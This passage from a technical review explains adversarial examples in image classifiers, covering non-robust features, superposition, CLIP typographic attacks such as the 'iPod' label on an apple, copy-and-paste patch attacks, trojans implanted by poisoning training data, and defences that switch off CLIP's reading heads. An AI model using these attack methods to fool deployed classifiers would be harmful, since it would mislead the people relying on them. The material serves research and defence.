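The score measures transfer, and networks with the same design and training data might share a bug, so Crawford and colleagues checked the score in two other ways. Training on ordinary relabelled adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling, roughly as in 2019. With Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, the accuracies fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. They also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images slightly. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but the non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the correct label.

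The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed at 0.013 of the brightness range, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. A developer who removes bugs this way may get better results against very weak attacks, but the network may still fail at the standard budget.

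### Can the fragile patterns be part of what people see?

Ilyas and colleagues mostly treat robust and non-robust features as separate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that the two are often entangled. For example, a network might recognise a dog partly by the texture of its nose. A small perturbation can change that texture in a way that looks meaningless on its own, even though the texture is part of something people recognise.

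To test this, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, so that the networks would rely on non-robust features. They then tested the networks on robustified images, in which only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the network trained with random relabelling scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on images made with robust networks, while the one trained with fixed relabelling scored only 11.1% to 14.3%. On the nine ImageNet classes, where chance is about 11%, fixed relabelling did better, scoring 21.8% to 24.4%.

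This argument assumes that robustified images contain no separate non-robust patterns, but Crawford and colleagues give reason to doubt this. In their replication, a network trained on robustified images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 altered patterns that other networks shared, so bugs don't explain the shortfall. When Crawford and colleagues used this network to make a second set of robustified images, they looked much more like the 2019 control images than like the first set, which suggests that the network had still learned non-robust features.

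They interpret this as further evidence of entanglement. If a robust feature, such as the shape of a dog, consists partly of fragile details, any training set that includes the shape also includes those details, and ordinary training can use either. But the procedure may also have left unrelated fragile patterns in the images, which would explain both this result and Springer and colleagues' scores.

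If fragile features are often parts of visible objects, a faithful explanation could describe them in terms that people understand, perhaps as "nose texture", even though the perturbation itself looks like noise. The conclusion that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful would then apply only to patterns unconnected to visible objects.

### Useful for which kind of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful beyond ordinary training with labels. They made robustified and control versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on them with three methods that don't use labels: matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method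 reached with the original images.

The worst-case ratio across the three methods and ordinary training was 0.791 for the robustified images but 0.307 for the control images, which are supposed to contain only non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method, not real features.

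That conclusion depends on defining a real feature as one that works for every method. In the control images, the visible content comes from a randomly chosen photograph and has no connection with the label. A method trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern instead of the visible object, so the linear classifier may have had no useful features as input. The result shows that these methods don't learn the patterns, but the patterns can still predict the label.

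The same study gives stronger evidence about transfer. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Two networks trained on similar data are therefore vulnerable to the same perturbations only if they also learn similar features from it, which depends on the training method.

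### What survives of the claim

The paper's best-supported claim is that standard attacks on ordinary image classifiers often alter patterns that help classify new, unaltered images. The fixed relabelling experiment shows this most clearly, and several groups have reproduced it. Mouton and colleagues extended the random relabelling experiment to five kinds of medical image. On tissue slides, a network trained only on relabelled adversarial examples reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, although the leakage Goh identified may account for part of this result.

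Their other results give developers a reason to consider adversarial training even if nobody attacks the system. On ordinary tissue slides, a standard network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one scored 76.08%. When the researchers altered the slides with blur, noise and similar corruptions, the standard network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. A developer who chose by ordinary test accuracy would therefore have picked the network that did worse on corrupted slides. The adversarially trained network also did better on corrupted images in three of the other four data sets.

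The broader versions of the claim have not held up. Some adversarial examples are bugs, the training method matters as well as the data, and robustified images don't reliably produce robust networks. The claim about interpretability remains open, because none of these experiments identifies the fragile patterns or shows how a network represents them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) examines how networks represent these patterns.

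## Superposition: tracing attacks to features that share dimensions

The relabelling experiments showed that many perturbations contain patterns that help classify real photographs. They didn't show how a network stores those patterns, or why a faint change can affect the classification more than a visible object does. One proposed answer is that a layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature also changes the measured values of others. An attacker could change many features slightly so that these side effects add up.

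### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in very small networks. Each network receives a list of feature values x, squeezes it into a shorter vector h, and tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature's sparsity is the fraction of the time it is zero.

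In the simplest case, two features share one dimension, whose value is h. The first feature pushes h up and the second pushes it down. If only the first is active, at 0.6, then h is 0.6. The network reads the first feature as max(0, h), which is 0.6, and the second as max(0, −h), which is 0. The readout fails only when both features are active at once, which happens on 0.25% of inputs if each is independently active on 5% of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that a ReLU can recover two such features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear readout loses at least half of each feature's variance.

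Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features were made sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose every direction has length 1 and the network reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j. Since h is a weighted sum of the feature directions, the reading is

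v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the rest is interference. On ordinary inputs the interference is usually small, because few features are active and their contributions partly cancel. A slightly negative bias removes most of what remains.

For example, suppose 400 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1. This is realistic, since two random directions in a 100-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.1, positively or negatively. If an ordinary input activates four of the 400 at 0.5 each, the interference is 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, and a bias of −0.2 cancels it. An attacker raises all 400 by 0.025. The L2 size of this change is 0.025 × √400 = 0.5, and the target's reading rises by 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1.0. A change of the same size to the target feature alone would raise the reading by only 0.5. The best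 attack changes every feature in proportion to its overlap, including the target, and raises the reading by about 1.12. Where an overlap is negative, the attacker lowers the feature.

This is Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, applied to features instead of pixels. The attacker's advantage depends on how many features the layer represents per dimension. If M features are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, the best attack moves a feature's reading about √(M/m) times as far as a change of the same size to that feature alone. Without superposition the ratio is 1, so the attacker gains nothing by changing other features.

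The calculation assumes that the attacker can set feature values directly. Someone attacking an image classifier can change only pixels, and may not find a small change to the image that nudges all 400 features the right way. But a real network has many layers, and Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the false activations an attacker creates in one layer can serve as the nudges for an attack on the next. They also suggest that perturbations look like noise because they combine many features that are unrelated except that they overlap with the target.

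### Changing superposition and robustness in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with input changes a tenth as large as the average input, measured by L2 norm. Gradient attacks worked poorly when features were very sparse, because most ReLU outputs were zero and gave no gradient. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The ratio above suggests that this is because the harm, if it is a squared error, should grow with the square of √(M/m), which is the number of features per dimension.

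Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time, since sparser features lead to more superposition. They used a more conventional attack, which added a little random noise and then took one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs, like the two in the one-dimensional example. They don't know why. One possibility is that overlap within such a pair is entirely negative, and a ReLU removes negative interference whenever the feature it reads is inactive.

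Changing the sparsity also changed the inputs that the networks in this comparison faced. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide part of the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. They also ran the experiment in reverse, which avoids the problem, by training new networks on equal parts ordinary and adversarial inputs and comparing them with ordinary networks at the same sparsity. The adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that the researchers examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

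Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input. Gorton and Lewis found that their robust networks were often less vulnerable than the number of features per dimension predicted, so the pattern of overlaps probably matters as well as the total.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers can't count how many share each dimension. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as a substitute. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5, and trained autoencoders on the activations at four depths. With the same number of active features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained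 networks' activations more accurately than the ordinary network's.

The researchers take the lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, because crowded features should be harder for an autoencoder to separate. They write that they can think of no other change that would lower the error. But adversarial training might also make activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also object that the researchers didn't test for other causes of the lower error.

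Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features each image activated. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for ordinary photographs, 128 for FGSM images and 351 for PGD images. The PGD figure matches the interference account's prediction that the attack works by activating many features at once. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need more features to reconstruct any unfamiliar input. Repeating the count on blurred or noisy photographs would help distinguish the two explanations.

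### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues built a classification task in which they could calculate the correct label after any change to the input. Each class has its own set of input values, and the correct label is the class whose values have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class.

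Let W_e be the weights that produce the narrow layer, and let w_s and w_t be the vectors that the network uses to score the source and target classes. A perturbation δ changes the target's lead over the source by (w_t − w_s) · W_e δ. For a fixed L2 size, this is largest when

δ is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, each class's inputs pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector used to score that class. How much the attack changes a class's inputs therefore depends on how that class's direction lines up with w_t − w_s.

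Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker lowers the inputs of class 1 and raises those of class 2. If class 3 lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), the attacker leaves its inputs unchanged. If it lies at (0.71, −0.71), the best attack lowers its inputs 1.41 times as much as those of class 1. The attack then changes class 3 the most, although it is neither the source nor the target, which would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the inputs.

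The researchers compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the formula is the gradient of the target class's lead over the source class, and PGD follows gradients. The two would also agree in a linear network without superposition.

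Removing the superposition is a better test. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network put the class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any change large enough to alter the prediction also altered the correct label. The researchers then increased crowding by adding classes while keeping the layer's width fixed. The table gives the robust accuracy for two widths.

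| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100% even though no attack succeeded without compression, perhaps because robust accuracy also counts inputs the network got wrong before the attack. In a third test, the researchers kept one class direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

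### Why an attack would transfer

The interference account could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. The best attack depends only on the dot products between feature directions, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together. Two networks with completely different weights can therefore share the same best attack, provided their features have the same arrangement relative to one another.

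Elhage and colleagues suggested that the arrangement depends on which features tend to occur together. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying how the classes' inputs were linked in the training data. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

| Training data | Similarity of arrangement (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
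|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All classes linked in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Independent inputs don't favour any one arrangement of directions, so each network learned its own. In the ring, each class tended to be active together with its neighbours, which nearly fixed the order of the directions. Li and colleagues found that transfer between real networks also depends on the training method, so the data alone can't explain all of it. If the interference account is right, the training method would have to influence the arrangement too.

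Gorton and Lewis extend the idea to the relabelling experiment. They propose that perturbations combine useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network can learn something about real photographs from the perturbations. They didn't test this. If they are right, non-robust features and superposition partly describe the same weakness, the first as patterns in the data and the second as the way the network stores those patterns.

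### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues tested the account on photographs by training vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions.

For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the image towards each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target, and compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps between class vectors. In one attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", as predicted. The table gives the average correlation at a budget of 2/255 for this experiment and for a repeat on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

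| Dimensions | Transformer: correlation | Transformer: clean accuracy | Transformer: accuracy under attack | ResNet-50: correlation | ResNet-50: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 11.5% | 0.80 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 12.9% | 0.69 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 13.4% | 0.46 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 13.8% | 0.33 | 97.2% |

The transformer with the strongest correlation misclassified about 41% of ordinary test images, so it poorly represents classifiers that people would use. The ResNet-50 shows the same trend and classifies at least 94.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so low accuracy is unlikely to have caused the correlation.

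The number of dimensions alone explains part of the trend. A successful attack has to move the activations at least partly in the direction that favours the target over the source. A random movement that does so has an average cosine with that direction of about 0.64 in two dimensions and about 0.26 in ten. The correlation would therefore probably fall somewhat even if the attacks made no special use of overlap.

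In the synthetic task, giving each class its own dimension stopped every attack, but in the transformers, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten barely changed accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue against a rival explanation, that a narrow layer makes a network fragile simply by reducing its capacity. Widening the layer raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from 50.2% to 77.2%, as one would expect from greater capacity, but it gave almost no protection against attacks. The same result also shows that overlap between the class vectors affected the form of the attacks much more than their success. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, but the experiment didn't measure them.

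The researchers also trained transformers without a narrow layer. With their usual penalty on large weights, 29 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the final activations, and the correlation was only 0.14. With a penalty 20 times stronger, six dimensions were enough and the correlation rose to 0.79. Developers who use strong weight penalties may therefore cause interference without intending to.

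### Does adversarial training always reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should usually reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a different measure. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated each feature's share p_i of the total activation. The number of effective features is

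F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% in small networks that separated only two classes of handwritten digits or clothing, but reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten classes. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in late layers rose up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity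 loses some.

This finding may be compatible with the ResNet18 result from Gorton and Lewis, although the two seem to conflict. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes leave the same design much less spare capacity than the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so Bereska and colleagues' explanation would predict fewer effective features there. Gorton and Lewis also measured reconstruction error, while Bereska and colleagues measured how evenly activation is spread. A rise in effective features doesn't necessarily mean more interference, since a wide layer can store additional features at right angles until it runs out of dimensions. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and are useful mainly for comparing networks measured in the same way.

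*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features a network drops when adversarial training does reduce superposition. The experiment used the same toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6.0 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

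The way the data is constructed nearly guarantees this result. At 90% sparsity, a typical input has about three large features active, each with a value between 5.4 and 6. The attacker can change the input by a tenth of the average input size, or about 0.9, which is several times what is needed to erase or fake a small feature, since those have values of at most 0.2. Dropping small features also adds little to the network's loss, because an error of the same relative size counts 900 times less for a small feature than for a large one. Because the task has no class labels, these features don't meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently made the network drop more features.

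Still, the experiment suggests another explanation for the earlier results. Adversarial training may remove features because they are fragile, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. A robust network would then have less superposition even if overlap had contributed little to its vulnerability before adversarial training.

### Are robust networks easier to reverse-engineer?

Elhage and colleagues predicted that robust networks might be easier to interpret, because their features should interfere less. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested a version of this on GPT-2 Small, a language model rather than a classifier. Elimadi trained two copies from the same weights, one normally and the other on text whose word vectors an attack had perturbed. Elimadi then tested both on completing sentences such as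 "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Their accuracies were 99.6% and 99.4%.

At the relevant positions in the sentences, sparse autoencoders found 1,196 active features in the robust copy, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, the set of internal connections that is enough to reproduce it. The test keeps the highest-ranked connections unchanged and gives all the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name remains.

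| Share of the preference recovered | Connections needed, ordinary copy | Connections needed, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model has 32,491 connections. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so equal entries may hide a small difference. Using the robust copy would greatly reduce the number of connections a researcher has to study for a nearly complete account of the behaviour, but not for a rough one. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust copies and with a second body of training text. But the experiment covered only one task in one small model, and it doesn't show that reduced interference made the circuits smaller.

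### Sufficient, necessary or main cause

The synthetic experiments are good evidence that superposition alone can cause adversarial examples. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, attacks succeeded when the classes had to share dimensions and failed when each class had its own.

Adversarial examples can occur without superposition, as the researchers acknowledge. Goodfellow and colleagues' softmax classifier misclassified almost every adversarial digit, although it had no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions and had 784 dimensions for its ten class vectors.

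Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples in real image classifiers, partly because it could explain many findings at once, including why attacks transfer between networks, why perturbations look like noise and why robust networks lose accuracy. But other theories explain several of the same findings, and a theory can explain many findings while accounting for little of the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues expect the main cause to vary between networks, because an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. That weakness may be interference between features in a network that packs many features into few dimensions, and something else in a network with more dimensions to spare. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

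A direct test would reduce the overlap between features in a real classifier, change as little else as possible, and then attack the classifier. Gorton and Lewis had no method for this. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a possible starting point. In its experiments on language models, reducing interference made it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. The study leaves open whether making features more nearly perpendicular would also make a network harder to attack.

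## Using interpretability tools to predict a classifier's mistakes: ImageNet models and CLIP

Most of the studies described so far start from an attack and look for its cause. Researchers can also study a network first, predict an input that will fool it, and test the prediction. Stevinson and colleagues did this with a formula for small networks, and Liang and colleagues did much the same for text with their hot phrases. With large image classifiers, researchers have mostly worked from pictures of what the network responds to. A person can usually see and describe the mistakes they find this way.

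### A map of one layer

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied GoogLeNet, the network that had labelled Goodfellow and colleagues' panda a gibbon. For each small region of an image, a layer of this network produces a vector of activations, which may have 512 entries. An activation atlas is a map of the vectors that the layer typically produces. The researchers built it as follows:

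1. Run a million training images through the network and record the vector at one random position in each.
2. Use a program such as UMAP to place the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the vectors in each cell.
4. For each cell, adjust an artificial image step by step until it produces activations similar to the average. This is called feature visualisation.
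5. Label each cell with the class it supports most.

They estimated how much an activation vector h supports class c as h · ∇ₕz_c, where z_c is the score for that class. FGSM uses the same kind of first-order approximation, but applies it to the pixels instead of a hidden layer.

To see how the network tells two similar classes apart, Carter and colleagues arranged the cells by how much more they support one class than the other. One cell that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" showed something round, shiny and metallic, and it supported "steam locomotive" even more strongly. The network was apparently using its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks. One cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to a ball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

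The researchers therefore pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the label changed to "great white shark". With a larger ball, it changed to "baseball". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan was less effective at changing the label to "wok". This was consistent with the atlas, where the noodle cells favoured "wok" only slightly.

For each attack, they then tried ten versions of the patch on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches produced the intended wrong label on about two in five images, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the attack patches didn't work just by covering up the whale.

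These rates come from a single network and from class pairs that looked promising. Carter and colleagues say many comparisons produce no such patch, and that patches optimised directly against a network work far more reliably. An atlas also shows only activations that occur in the sampled images, so it is little help with unusual combinations of features. But the researchers did use it to find mistakes they hadn't known to look for.

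### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained together to match images with captions. A developer can use it as a classifier without further training by writing a caption for each class, such as "a photo of an apple", and choosing the caption that best matches the image.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. They found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons, the researchers judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

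OpenAI researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's neurons to see how CLIP could classify ImageNet photographs. The classifier's scores depend on how active each neuron is, regardless of what activated it. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, one neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog could therefore make CLIP label it "piggy bank".

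In the best-known demonstration, the researchers taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP labelled it an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than in its answer for the apple without the paper. In an automated version, the researchers wrote a word at the same eight places on every image. When they wrote "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP labelled it "pizza" with 83.7% confidence, and its confidence in "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. It labelled a photograph of a meerkat "iPod" with 95.5% confidence when they wrote that word on it.

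The table shows some of the results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, as given in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

| Text added | Wrong label | Pixels changed | Success rate | How the researchers found the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% | Studying neurons |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% | Trying class names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% | Studying neurons |
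| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% | Studying neurons |

The researchers found the attack words "iPod", "pizza" and "rifle" by trying out short class names, and studying neurons didn't consistently produce stronger attacks. It did produce words that a search through class names would have missed, such as "meow". The idea of the attack came only partly from the neurons. According to the credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the discovery that it used text to classify images.

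Correct labels have the opposite effect. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 test images. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100% when the pasted name was correct.

These mistakes happen partly because CLIP has to choose from a fixed list of captions. They are less common when the list includes captions that mention a label stuck to an object, so CLIP seems to represent both the apple and the paper even when it answers "iPod".

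A catalogue of neurons can't predict every mistake, because some concepts have no dedicated neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that CLIP represents the city as a direction in activation space or as some more complicated pattern.

### Why small budgets don't cover these changes

Writing that covers 7% of a 224 by 224 pixel image affects about 3,500 pixels, or 10,500 colour values. If it changes each value by half the brightness range, the L2 length of the change is 0.5 × √10,500, or about 51, compared with roughly 2.5 for Szegedy and colleagues' ostrich perturbations. The L-infinity size is 0.5, about 32 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy within that budget is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier handles a written label or a pasted object.

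The correct label still has to be the same after the change. A person sees an apple with a piece of paper on it, so "iPod" is clearly wrong. But if a baseball fills most of the picture, "baseball" is a reasonable answer, and the image is no longer a good adversarial example.

A visible object also gives the developer a hypothesis to test on other images, such as "baseballs make whales look like sharks", whereas small perturbations usually look like noise even when magnified. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* that even an artificial patch that looks like a recognisable object may fool the network through a hidden pattern, so they prefer to paste in natural images.

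### Do the tools find more than a simpler search?

Casper and colleagues automated this search with a program called SNAFUE, so that nobody has to study the network by eye. For a source class and a target class, it works as follows:

1. Optimise ten artificial patches that make the network give images of the source class the target label.
2. Compare the activations that these patches produce in the network's second-to-last layer with those of 265,457 natural images.
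3. Take the 300 most similar natural images, leaving out any for which the target is among the network's ten likeliest labels.
4. Paste them into 50 source images and keep the ten that raise the confidence in the target most.

The program found working patches for all nine successful ImageNet copy-and-paste attacks that the researchers knew of, and it found many new attacks. Patches showing cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. These two mistakes probably occur because cats appear with cartons, and children with tricycles, in the training photographs. Other mistakes seem to come from the network's own features. For example, patches showing black and white birds made it label images as killer whales.

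The researchers then ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. A patch's success rate was the share of images that the network gave the target label with the patch, minus the share it gave that label without the patch. Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%. In a control experiment, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of these met the same threshold.

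This doesn't mean that SNAFUE is worse than a trivial method, because a patch cut from a photograph of a tricycle may show a tricycle, which makes "tricycle" a defensible label. SNAFUE tries to exclude such patches. A fairer comparison would put randomly chosen natural images through the same final selection, to show how much the network's activations contribute to the search.

SNAFUE did much worse with unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine or a street sign. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images, while the artificial patches usually did.

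To measure how many of a network's flaws a tool finds, researchers need to know which flaws the network has. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore implanted 12 flaws in an ImageNet network by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images. Adding a smiley emoji to test images then made the network classify 95.8% of them as "bullfrog", and it classified 30.8% of test images that contained a real fork as "cicada".

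They first tested 16 attribution tools on images that already contained one of the implanted patches. A good tool's heat map should have highlighted the patch. Most of the tools struggled to do better than an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network at all. The test was easier than searching for an unknown flaw, because a developer doing that wouldn't have images that contain the trigger.

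The researchers then tested seven existing methods that need no such images because they generate pictures from the network itself. They judged each method by how well it helped people identify the triggers. Four of the seven were forms of feature visualisation, the technique behind the atlas. The best on average was an attack that optimises patches through an image generator, which keeps the patches recognisable. SNAFUE uses this attack as its first step. In the 2022 paper, Casper and colleagues report that this attack and SNAFUE did best overall, and that people did better with several methods than with one.

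Implanted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, since networks tend to learn them unusually strongly. The benchmark can show that a tool misses obvious flaws, but a tool that does well on it may still miss subtle ones.

### Switching off the parts that read

Once researchers know which parts of CLIP read text, they can try to remove them. Newer versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, in which attention heads carry information from patches across the image to one position, the class token. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on added text. The few heads that scored high were all in the second half of the network.

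The researchers then went through the heads in order of this score, switching off each one whose removal improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. They removed at most 10.1% of the heads, and accuracy on an ImageNet subset with added text rose by up to 22.06 points. When they varied how much these heads attended to the patches, the attack grew stronger or weaker accordingly, which is good evidence that the heads transmit the text.

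Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, a task that requires little reading. Misleading text in the images lowered the model's accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, and switching off attention heads restored up to 19.3 points.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the reading heads by learning a separate dictionary of features for each head, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they collected the images that activate it and used CLIP to measure how similar those images are. This similarity measure, the Clarity Score, needs no labels. Images that activate a "cat" feature resemble one another, but images that activate a text feature may have only the writing in common, so a head whose features have low average similarity is probably a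 reading head. A second score measures whether a feature becomes more active when the head attends more to patches that contain text.

The table gives accuracies averaged over five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix is an earlier defence that learns an addition to the captions from labelled images.

| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic text images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
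| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
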